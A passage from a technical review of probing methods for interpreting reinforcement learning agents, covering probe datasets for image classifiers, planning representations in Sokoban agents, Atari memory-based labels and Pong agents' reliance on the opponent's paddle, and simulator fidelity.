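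In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) made the opposite comparison, keeping a trained network fixed and changing the probe dataset. Their network was an image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unlike an agent, it took no actions, so its outputs did not affect its later inputs.

The two probe datasets were photographs with labelled objects, 19,733 from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal. Each neuron received one label from each dataset, naming the object that activated it most strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so neurons that respond to two objects account for few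 of the disagreements.

They also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared the directions of the probes' weights. The probes worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two directions for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a much higher similarity, 0.44, between probes for two different objects, sinks and toilets, though the networks and training methods were different.

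Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the mix of images is the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A probe for "bed" could therefore use different surroundings in each dataset.

Two probes with low similarity could still agree about an image, because quite different weights can give nearly the same answers when many activations are correlated. Running each probe on the other dataset's images would test this directly, but Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report doing so. Their evidence is stronger for the neuron labels, where the conclusion itself changed, than for the probes, where only the weights are known to have changed.

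They also propose a way to measure how well a probe dataset represents a network's training data. They reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it, using only the probe images, to reproduce the network's original predictions. Its accuracy should be close to 100% with a perfectly suitable dataset, but it was 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Some of the difference between the two datasets may be due to size, since ADE20k has almost twice as many images. Researchers could retrain an agent's last layer in the same way to reproduce its original moves. This would need no concept labels, and using datasets of equal size would remove the advantage of the larger one.

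### Fixed agents and changed states

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have both retrained an agent without a concept and varied the probe states. Allchin came closest to the image experiment by probing the same frozen agents on their own runs and on random play. The choice of probe states changed the verdict for only 14 of 153 hidden machines.

Allchin's reason for using both sources applies to agents in general, but not to image classifiers. A skilled agent may keep its environment in a small set of states. Always giving the most common answer is then a strong baseline on the agent's own runs, and a probe has little room to beat it. Random play spreads the states more evenly but includes situations that the agent rarely creates.

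Lomasov and colleagues' sparse linear probes, when trained on standard chess, averaged 82.1% accuracy over the six themes on standard positions and 73.9% on Chess960. Probes trained and tested on both kinds of position together averaged 82.8%. This does not establish that mixed training solves the problem, because the mixed test set includes standard positions, which could hide continued failures on Chess960. Reporting the mixed probes' accuracy on the Chess960 positions separately would show whether one set of weights works for both.

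## Labels that depend on what the agent does next: Sokoban

Almost all the concept functions described so far take a board and return a value fixed by the rules of the game or by a formula. Testing whether an agent plans ahead requires labels for what the agent is about to do, which the board alone does not determine. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) let the agent finish each game, then labelled every earlier state with what happened afterwards.

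The game is Sokoban, in which a player moves around a small grid of walls and floor and must push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner is stuck for good, so a careless early push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent's network is recurrent, which means it carries activations over from one move to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 activations for each square of the 8 × 8 board, so its memory has the same layout. The agent has no search like AlphaZero's and no built-in simulator for trying out moves. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

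Guez and colleagues, who introduced this architecture in 2019, found that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before moving. This suggests that they use the time to plan. Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in the activations.

### One class per square

They defined two concepts that each give every square one of five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. "Agent approach direction" is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The class is NEVER if the agent does not do this in the rest of the episode.

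The concept function therefore needs more inputs than the c(s) of the chess studies:

c(s, q, h, θ)

Here s is the current board, q is the square, h is the sequence of earlier boards in the episode, and θ is the agent's weights. The earlier boards matter because the agent has a memory, and the weights matter because they determine what it does next.

The labelling program runs the agent to the end of the episode and records each board, move and set of activations. For each time step and each square, it then finds the first move from that step onward that takes the agent onto the square. The square's approach class is the direction of this move, or NEVER if there is no such move. The program finds the push class in the same way, using the first push that moves a box off the square.

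An invented level has an open 3 × 3 room and a single box. The agent starts at row 2, column 1, written (2, 1). The box is at (2, 2) and the target is at (3, 3). The agent solves the level in four moves. Every square not in the table has the label NEVER.

| Move about to happen | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Right, pushing the box to (2, 3) | (2, 2) RIGHT, (1, 2) UP, (1, 3) RIGHT, (2, 3) DOWN | (2, 2) RIGHT, (2, 3) DOWN |
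| Up | (1, 2) UP, (1, 3) RIGHT, (2, 3) DOWN | (2, 3) DOWN |
| Right | (1, 3) RIGHT, (2, 3) DOWN | (2, 3) DOWN |
| Down, pushing the box onto the target | (2, 3) DOWN | (2, 3) DOWN |

Another agent might push the box down first and then right, which takes six moves. The push class of (2, 2) would then be DOWN instead of RIGHT, even though the starting board is the same. Both labels are correct because each describes a different agent. The chess label "capture_happens_next_move" also depended on a choice, but a human made that choice. The Sokoban label depends on the choice of the agent being tested, which is necessary to support a claim about that agent's plans.

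### A new dataset for every checkpoint

The levels came from Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated Sokoban puzzles. To train the probes, Bush and colleagues collected 106,600 transitions (single steps of play) by running the final agent for 3,000 episodes on the "unfiltered" training levels, the same set it had learned from. They collected another 25,700 transitions for testing from 1,000 episodes on the unfiltered validation levels. Each transition has 64 squares, so the probes had about 6.8 million labelled squares to train on for each concept.

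The number of independent examples is much smaller, because consecutive states share most of their labels. In the small level above, each move changes the class of only one square per concept. But the training and test states come from different levels, so near-copies from one episode cannot appear in both sets, as they could with AlphaZero's chess positions.

The main advantage of this method is that the states come from the agent's own play, so they follow the target distribution for claims about how the agent behaves on ordinary Boxoban levels. However, the program can label only states that the agent reaches, and the labels go out of date as soon as the agent changes.

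Bush and colleagues also studied when the concepts appear during training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million and built a separate dataset for each, with 1,000 episodes for training the probes and 500 for testing them. McGrath and colleagues used one fixed dataset for all checkpoints, but Bush and colleagues could not, because its labels would have described what a different agent did next.

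The probes' scores rose early in training, perhaps because the network came to represent its future behaviour better, or because that behaviour became easier to predict. An early agent that wanders at random has no plan to detect, and its next steps would be hard to predict from any activations. Changes in the mix of states may also have affected the scores. A thousand failed episodes of nearly 120 steps each contain almost 120,000 states, while a thousand training-level episodes of the final agent contain about 36,000.

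Using only the first state of each episode would remove part of this problem. Every checkpoint can start from the same levels, so the boards would be identical and only the labels could differ. A probe trained on the raw board separately for each checkpoint would then roughly indicate how predictable that checkpoint's behaviour is.

Checkpoints with higher probe scores also gained more from standing still for five steps. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent uses the concepts to plan, but both measures could rise because the agent is getting better at the game.

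Their test of the final agent during those five steps is more convincing. While the agent stands still, the board and the labels stay the same, but the network runs its layers 15 more times. The probes' scores rose over these 15 runs, which only a change in the activations can explain.

### Failed episodes and changed plans

The labels record what the agent did, which may differ from what it was planning at the time. The difference matters most when the agent fails. An episode ends when all the boxes are on targets, or at a random limit between 115 and 120 steps. If the agent fails 2.7% of the test levels, 1,000 episodes include 27 failures, which contribute about 3,200 states, or roughly 12% of the test data.

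In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent with this architecture and observed that once a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out. In such an episode, squares on the circle are labelled with a direction and the remaining boxes are labelled NEVER. A square that the agent would have entered just after the time limit is also labelled NEVER. If the network still represents a route for one of the boxes, a probe that reads it correctly will be scored as wrong.

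The agent also walks in circles in levels it can still solve, mostly within the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does this to gain time for planning, since making it stand still for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. Box plans were also less settled at the start of a circle, where the probe for box directions scored 51%, compared with 68% at the same time steps in other episodes. If they are right, the approach labels include squares that the agent crosses only to gain time.

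Taufeeque and colleagues dropped the first five steps of each episode from their own probe data because the plan is still forming during those steps. The labels then match the plan better, but the scores apply only to plans that have had time to settle. Reporting solved and failed episodes separately would also help, but neither group describes doing so.

### Probe scores against the board

Most squares are NEVER, so Bush and colleagues use the macro F1 score instead of accuracy. For each class,

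F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's answers for that class that are correct, and R is the share of the class's squares that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes. If 90% of squares are NEVER, a probe that always gives that answer has a macro F1 of only 0.19.

One kind of probe took as input the 32 activations at the square in question, and another took the activations of the 3 × 3 block around it. The baselines received the same squares of the raw board. The table gives averages of the published scores for each class.

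| Probe input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 |

Widening the input raises the board scores by about 0.25 but the activation scores by at most 0.08. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores most of the information about a square in the activations at that square.

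The baselines are rather weak, though. The baseline probe receives only one square or nine, while the agent's activations at one square combine information from all over the board. An untrained network would also combine some of this information. A fair test would feed the boards from the trained agent's episodes into an untrained copy and keep the trained agent's labels, because both the boards and the labels would change if the untrained copy played its own episodes.

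The baseline scores also help resolve an ambiguity in the paper. Bush and colleagues write that the approach class is LEFT if the agent steps onto the square from the left, but also that the classes correspond to the agent's direction of movement, which in this case is right. Because the agent can enter a box's square only by pushing the box ahead of it, the second definition gives every square with a box the same class for both concepts. The one-square baseline predicted only NEVER and RIGHT, and 27.07% of its RIGHT predictions were correct for each concept. This match would be unlikely unless the baseline predicted RIGHT for boxes and the labels followed the second definition.

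Other ways of describing the same future behaviour gave lower scores. One-square probes were somewhat worse at predicting which way the agent would next leave a square than which way it would enter. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but were only slightly better than a baseline given the whole board. The researchers conclude that the agent does not store its plan as a list of upcoming moves.

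The definition also had to change for Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes found little evidence of the original approach concept but could detect a version limited to the next 16 steps. This is not surprising, because the agent has to visit every square with food to finish a level, so whether it will ever step on a given square again reveals little about its current plan. Bush and colleagues arrived at the new version "after experimentation" and call these results very preliminary. Testing several versions on the same episodes can produce a good score by chance, so the 16-step version needs testing on new episodes.

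### Steering the agent along a probe's direction

To find out whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues changed its activations during play. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each class. Adding this list to the activations g at a square,

g′ = g + w

makes the probe more likely to answer with that class. If the agent uses the same information to choose its route, the route should change too.

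They built two sets of levels by hand. In one, all the boxes and targets are in the same part of the board, and the agent can reach them by a short or a long path. In the other, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Normally the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the weights for NEVER along the short option at every step, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long option until the agent had taken it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they used random weights of similar overall size.

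| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results make it unlikely that the probes detect only information that correlates with the route but plays no part in choosing it. The control also rules out that any change of this size would work equally well, although the random weights succeeded surprisingly often. With only two routes available, disturbing one may sometimes be enough to send the agent down the other. The results for random weights also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of weights.

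Taking the long way is a mistake, but a third set of levels makes it unlikely that the changes simply damage the agent's play. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent normally does this and solves none of the 200 levels. When the researchers added the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, the agent solved levels it had failed. Which of the two changes worked depended on the layer.

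It is less clear whether the NEVER weights represent that the agent will not use a square or that it cannot, as if there were a wall. Leaving them out reduced the success rate much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. If the NEVER weights also activated a separate probe for walls, the second explanation would be more likely.

The layer with the best probe score is not always the best one to steer. The one-square probes predicted pushes best from layer 2, but changing layer 3 was more effective. Bush and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in an agent without recurrence, where changing the first layer worked very well even though later layers had better probe scores.

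The hand-made levels follow the same rules as the training levels but are much simpler, and most of their difficulty lies in one choice between two routes. This makes a change of route easy to recognise, much as the forced positions did in the behavioural tests for Hex. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and mirroring only 25 designs. The copies help check that the method works in all four directions, but the 200 levels are not independent tests.

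### Steering on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise these levels because most of them need no long-term planning. They ran their own test at 24,000 steps from Boxoban's hard levels, which greedy play cannot solve. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the desired direction. They also set the outputs for the other classes to zero.

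On average, the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often did not make pushes that would have left a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as successful if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below the success rates of over 90% in the hand-made levels.

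The two studies are hard to compare directly. Bush and colleagues changed several squares over many steps and looked at the whole route, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square and looked at the action. The studies also used separately trained agents. Taufeeque and colleagues say their agent concept is the same as in the earlier work, but they define it as the direction in which the agent leaves a square, the version that was harder to read from Bush and colleagues' agent.

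Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that represent future paths. In many of these, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box there in one particular direction.

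Changing these channels directly succeeded 53.2% of the time for the agent's direction, compared with 20.7% using the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

The channels also show a limit of having one class per square. Suppose two boxes will cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. The label is RIGHT until the first box has passed, but the network represents both moves from the start, with the later one in separate long-term channels. A probe trained on "the next push" has no class for the later move.

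### Levels unlike those in training

Probes can read the concepts on harder levels of the usual size. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent on unfiltered levels, and their probes reached F1 scores of 0.86 for box directions and 0.72 for agent directions on hard levels. They trained these probes on hard levels too, so the result does not show that a probe trained on easier levels would work on hard ones.

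Bush and colleagues also made stranger changes to the boards. Their probes still showed connected routes from boxes to targets on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards without an agent. They present these results in a few pictures, without a score. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it changed in three of five.

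A score would mean little for the boards that have no agent. Nothing on them moves, so the labelling program would return NEVER for every square, and each arrow of the plan would count as an error. The pictures are more informative than the labels for these boards, although in some of these levels the plan later disappeared without explanation.

Larger boards are a more demanding test. The last part of the network accepts only 10 × 10 boards (the usual 8 × 8 squares plus a border of walls), so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes for the agent's next action. On a separate collection of puzzles, this modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fit the usual size (45%), 38 of 203 that were too large in one dimension (19%) and 64 of 484 that were too large in both (13%). It failed more than half of the levels of normal size, so board size can't be the only problem. The probes also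 matched the original agent's action only 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels.

Long routes do seem to be a weakness. The modified agent solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 on, however long it stood still first. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the weights that extend a path from one square to the next by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. They report that the change keeps longer paths stable.

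Solving a large level shows that the network can still produce useful moves there, but it does not show how well the activations predict each square's class. A researcher could measure that by scoring the probes trained on ordinary levels, with their weights unchanged, on large levels labelled by the same program. The network would fail to solve large levels much more often than ordinary ones, so the solved episodes would need a separate score.

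## Labels read from a game's memory: Atari

A Sokoban agent receives the board square by square, so a program can label the same input that the network gets. An Atari agent usually receives only images, which don't mark which pixels are the ball. However, the game must store the ball's position somewhere in the console's working memory. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had just 128 bytes of it, and researchers run its games on an emulator that gives them access to all 128.

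The standard emulator package, the Arcade Learning Environment, provides the bytes in a game's memory but not their meanings. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out the meanings for 22 games. They mainly studied image encoders, networks that turn a screen into a list of numbers but do not play. They also probed a set of trained agents, with quite different results.

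### Finding the right bytes

Anand and colleagues consulted commented disassemblies, in which hobbyists had turned a game's machine code back into readable instructions and explained them. If the code that draws the ball reads the ball's vertical position from a certain byte, that byte's value is the label for the position. They used this information to build AtariARI, a program that returns the named variables with every frame.

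AtariARI's published total is 308 variables, although its table lists 41 for Asteroids and the entries for that game add up to 42. Pong has six variables: the vertical position of each paddle, the two coordinates of the ball and the two scores. Breakout has 35, most of which record whether a particular brick is still there.

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) instead found the bytes by experiment. People, random policies and trained agents played the games while a simple program located objects on the screen by colour. The researchers then looked for bytes that correlated with each object's position. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched how the picture changed.

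Changing a byte can show whether it affects the game, which a correlation alone cannot. According to *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, bytes 21 and 50 in Pong both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Either byte could serve as a label, but someone who wants to control the opponent needs to know that writing to byte 21 changes how it plays.

A byte may also need converting before it is useful. Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category rather than a number of pixels, and River Raid stores some positions as an anchor point plus an offset. A probe trained on the raw bytes would partly test whether the network uses the game programmer's encoding. OCAtari does these conversions for 44 games.

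Some things are missing from one or both interfaces. AtariARI omits the shields in Space Invaders and Coily, the snake in Q\*bert. Delfosse and colleagues also list Seaquest's oxygen bar as missing, although Anand and colleagues give it as an example of a variable they cover. The mazes in the Pac-Man games are not in memory, so a concept such as "a wall blocks the way left" would need a map drawn by hand.

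### A concept that needs two frames

With the variables named, a concept function is easy to write. Whether the ball in Pong is moving towards the player depends on two moments, so the function takes the memory at both:

c(mₜ₋₁, mₜ) = 1 if x(mₜ) > x(mₜ₋₁), and 0 otherwise

Here m is the memory's content and x(m) is the ball's horizontal position, which increases toward the agent's paddle on the right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the same test in a modified game to stop the opponent's paddle whenever the ball approaches the agent.

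This function gives wrong labels in at least two situations. One is when the agent wins a point. The ball disappears at the left edge and reappears near the middle, so its position has increased and the function returns 1 whichever way the new ball is going. Discarding the frames around each change of score would fix this.

The other error occurs when the ball bounces off the paddle. Atari agents typically choose an action only about once every four frames. If the ball moves towards the paddle for three of those frames and away from it for one, it is still further right than at the previous decision, so the function returns 1 although the ball is now moving away. Comparing the last two emulator frames, instead of the frames at the last two decisions, makes such errors much rarer.

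The network's input must contain the direction too. Anand and colleagues did not stack frames, so their encoders received very little information about it. Many agents receive the last four frames and can infer the direction from them. For a network that processes one frame at a time, a researcher could give the probe the activations from several moments. One of the probes in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), a study of networks that predict how their environment will change, takes three consecutive sets of activations. But such a probe can compute the direction itself by subtracting one position from the next, so success would show only that the network represents the ball's position.

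### When the memory and the screen disagree

Delfosse and colleagues measured how often the objects in memory match those on the screen. For each game, they ran a random policy and one or two trained agents for 500 frames each. They counted an object as a match if the positions given by the two methods were within five pixels of each other. The table gives the share of objects listed from memory that the screen method also found. DQN is a standard method for training Atari agents.

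| Object | Random play | DQN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: agent's paddle | 100% | 100% |
| Pong: opponent's paddle | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Pong: ball | 60.2% | 76.0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man: ghosts | 55.6% | 61.3% |
| Alien: eggs | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Average over all games | 90.5% | 88.9% |

In the other direction, every Pong ball found on the screen was also in memory, so the mismatches are balls that were in memory but that the screen method could not find. Some games make an object flicker by drawing it only in some frames, and some freeze the picture after an event such as the player's death while the memory stays as it was. Demon Attack and Yars' Revenge keep objects in memory before they appear or after they vanish. The screen method also misses objects that are covered by others, so these figures measure disagreement between the two methods, not errors in the memory labels.

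When the ball is invisible, a probe's score can be misleadingly low or high. If the ball's position keeps changing in memory, a network that takes in one image cannot determine it, and the probe scores low because the information was never in the input. If the position stays at one value until the next serve, the probe can gain accuracy without locating anything, by learning to output that value whenever the screen has no ball.

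Anand and colleagues dealt with flicker by merging the last two frames, keeping the higher value of each pixel, so that an object drawn in either frame appears in the merged image. However, a fast ball may appear in two positions, while the memory contains only one. Retraining the probe with the labels shifted by one frame in each direction would show whether the labels and images are misaligned in time.

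The safest course is to keep only states in which both methods agree. Delfosse and colleagues did this for their own collection of labelled frames, discarding game sequences in which the two methods did not find the same objects. However, this also removes frames with overlapping or flickering objects, which the agent still has to deal with.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) hides part of the screen but keeps the memory labels. An encoder trained directly on the labels reached an average accuracy of about 38%, compared with about 66% for the paper's method, which learns without labels. On complete screens, by contrast, Anand and colleagues had found that the encoder trained on the labels did better than all the others.

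### Repeated frames and variables that hardly change

Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on another 10,000. They made sure no test frame was identical to a training frame, but near-duplicates could remain. For example, two frames of Pong can have the ball and both paddles in the same places and differ only in the score at the top.

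Such frames are probably common in data from a good agent. The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with one kind of shot that the opponent could not return. An agent that wins 21 points with the same shot produces 21 nearly identical sequences. Splitting the training and test data by game would not help, because the shot recurs in every game. A better filter would compare only the bytes that matter for the concept and ignore the score. Anand and colleagues reduced the repetition by making their trained agent choose a random action 20% of the time.

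They also dropped variables that hardly changed, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of frames in which the variable has its i-th value. A constant has an entropy of 0, and the cut-off was 0.6. This is fairly lenient. If the logarithm is to base 2, a variable with two values passes even when one of them accounts for 85% of the frames.

For this reason, Anand and colleagues also report the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. On frames from random play, their untrained network was 54% accurate in Bowling and 53% in Freeway, but always guessing the most common value gives 43% in Bowling and 6% in Freeway. Allchin's correction for unbalanced data gives the network a score of roughly 0.19 in Bowling and 0.50 in Freeway.

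An average over a game's variables can also hide a failure. In Boxing, an encoder trained to predict later frames scored 0.79 for the clock but no more than 0.19 for any of the boxers' coordinates. The clock changes constantly and is easy to read, so the encoder could do well at its training task by representing little else.

### Random play and trained play

A random policy needs no training but rarely gets far into a game. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, OCAtari's 500 frames of random play contained no crab, clam, bear or finished igloo, though all four appeared in the frames from trained agents.

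Trained agents do not always encounter more kinds of object than random ones. In Pitfall, the random policy encountered crocodiles, ropes and tar pits, but the DQN agent did not. In Venture, goblins appeared only in random play and skeletons only in the DQN agent's frames. With so few frames, some of these differences may be due to chance, but neither source is complete. Delfosse and colleagues combined the two in their own dataset, taking 30% of the games from random play and 70% from a DQN agent. They also changed the memory so that some games started at later levels. Starting at later levels is a good way to collect rare objects, but an agent that never reaches those levels has not learned to represent the objects found only there, and they are outside its target distribution.

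Anand and colleagues collected all their data twice, once with a random policy and once with agents trained for 50 million steps by PPO, another standard method. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the 22 games.

| Network | Random play | PPO agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common value) | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Best encoder trained without labels | 0.68 | 0.62 |
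| Encoder trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PPO agent | not reported | 0.27 |

Taking frames from a PPO agent instead of a random one lowered the image encoders' average scores a little and left their ranking almost unchanged. Scores in some games changed more. In Breakout, the score of the best encoder trained without labels fell from 0.88 to 0.66, probably because a skilled player leaves the wall of bricks in many more patterns. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, it fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The PPO agent scored no points there, so its frames are unlikely to have come from much further into the game than the random agent's. The room number is one of AtariARI's variables, but the entropy filter removes it if neither player leaves the first room.

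### Trained agents did worse than an untrained network

The last row of the table is the only result about agents. Probes on the PPO agents' activations scored 0.27, well below probes on an untrained network given the same frames. In Pong, the agent averaged the maximum score of 21, but probes on its activations scored 0.09, about the same as the 0.10 for the untrained network. Tennis was the only game in which probes scored higher on the agent than on the untrained network.

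Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they do not establish that the agents fail to represent the objects in their games. The three largest gaps were in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where the agent's average reward was zero or negative, so it had little to learn from. Leaving these games out raises the agents' average only to 0.28, compared with 0.35 for the untrained network, so they don't fully explain the gap.

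The probes also had a very strict task. Each had to name the exact value of a byte out of 256 possibilities, and a near miss counted as an error. Suppose an agent's activations give the ball's height to within two pixels, with all five possible errors from −2 to +2 equally likely. The exact answer would then be right only 20% of the time. But if the ball's height varies evenly over 160 pixels, a probe that predicts it as a number would have

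r² = 1 − 2 / 2,133 ≈ 0.999

where 2 is the variance of the error and 2,133 is the variance of the height. The first probe would suggest that the agent hardly knows where the ball is, and the second that it knows almost perfectly.

To return the ball, a Pong agent has to know whether the ball is above or below its paddle, but it may not need the ball's absolute height. Probes for the heights of the ball and the paddle would do badly on a network that kept only the difference between them, even if it played perfectly. A concept function can compute "the ball is above the agent's paddle" from two bytes, and this would test the agent more fairly than the six separate variables. Probing earlier layers would also help, since Anand and colleagues tested only the encoder's output, and the layers before it still have the layout of the screen.

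### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height well. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation above 0.99 between the two heights.

They noticed this through agents that receive a list of objects from OCAtari and choose actions with a decision tree that people can read. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. These agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary agents that play from pixels.

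Earlier work had come close to this result. In 2021, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* described agents for a custom version of Pong that often won all 21 points against an opponent that always tracked the ball. Against a human, or an opponent that tracked the ball only half the time, the agents did no better than random actions. The researchers suspected that the opponent's paddle was the cause.

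Maps of which pixels matter to an agent did not reveal the problem. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. In the 2017 study, a similar map showed an agent attending to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached.

A fall in score is not proof either, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* points out that an agent may simply adapt badly to a changed game. Hiding something irrelevant, such as the on-screen score, would show how much any change to the picture disturbs the agent. The decision tree is stronger evidence because its rule can be read directly. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents could play both versions of the game, so the ball alone provides enough information.

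They suggest that the agents prefer the paddle because the ball flickers. That can't be the only reason, because *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same flaw in a custom Pong where the network receives the ball's exact position and speed as numbers.

### A dataset that separates the ball from the paddle

None of these studies found the problem with a probe, and an ordinary probe would have missed it. If a network represented only the opponent's paddle, a linear probe for the ball's height could still reach an r² of about 0.98, the square of the 0.99 correlation between the two. Exact memory labels do not prevent this, because the true positions of the ball and paddle are correlated.

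The dataset needs states in which the ball and the paddle are at different heights. A researcher can write to the memory as well as read it, so she can place the two independently and collect an equal number of examples of each of four cases.

| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Label: "the ball is in the upper half" | Answer from the paddle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 | 1 |
| High | Low | 1 | 0 |
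| Low | High | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 0 |

A probe that reads only the paddle is right in half of these cases, which gives a corrected score of 0. If the two heights matched in 98% of ordinary frames, the same probe would score 0.96 on those frames. For agents that take four frames as input, the game has to run for a few frames after the change, with the opponent held in place, so that all four images are consistent.

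The modified game that stops the opponent while the ball approaches the agent also breaks the link between the two heights, but it creates a new artefact. When the opponent's paddle is still, the ball is probably moving towards the agent, so a probe trained on this game to detect the ball's direction could succeed by detecting whether the opponent is moving. The game is therefore suitable for testing the ball's height but not its direction.

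States with a misplaced paddle are unfamiliar to the agent, so a low score could mean that the probe missed a concept the agent does represent. Training a second probe for the paddle's height on the same states helps check this. If that probe does well and the ball probe fails, unfamiliar images are a less likely explanation. Ordinary games also contain a few mismatches between paddle and ball, because the opponent follows the ball with a short delay.

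If both probes succeed, the agent represents both the ball and the paddle. Steering the agent along each probe's direction, as in Sokoban and in a similar test by Allchin, could show which one it uses. In Pong, the researcher would raise the represented height of the ball in one test and of the paddle in another. An agent that moves up only when the paddle's represented height is raised relies on the paddle.

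## From simulator to real world: navigation, driving and robots

An Atari emulator runs the actual game, but a robot simulator only approximates a house, a road or a workshop. Hammersborg and Strümke had this case in mind in 2022 when they wrote that simulated samples must resemble the agent's "true environment". A simulator can differ from the real environment in its labels, appearance and dynamics, and in which states occur and how often.

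### Four parts of fidelity

For a concept such as "obstacle within one metre", a simulator can compute the distance exactly, but the program has to choose where to measure from. The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) have cylindrical bodies 20 cm across and move through digital replicas of real houses. An obstacle 1.05 m from the cylinder's centre is only 0.95 m from its edge, so the concept is false if measured from the centre and true if measured from the edge. A real robot might measure the distance with a laser scanner that sweeps at one height and misses glass doors and table tops. If the scanner's readings were used as labels, a probe that correctly detected a glass door would be marked wrong.

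Appearance covers textures, lighting and sensor noise. A network trained on real images may hardly respond to smooth, evenly lit surfaces, causing a missed detection. Appearance can also cause a false detection if positive and negative examples look different for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, if every pedestrian in a driving simulator wears a bright jacket, a probe for "pedestrian ahead" can succeed by detecting bright jackets.

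Dynamics are the way the world responds to actions, including friction and delay. They can change a label even when the picture stays the same. A car with speed v, reaction delay d and braking deceleration a needs

stopping distance = v × d + v² / (2a)

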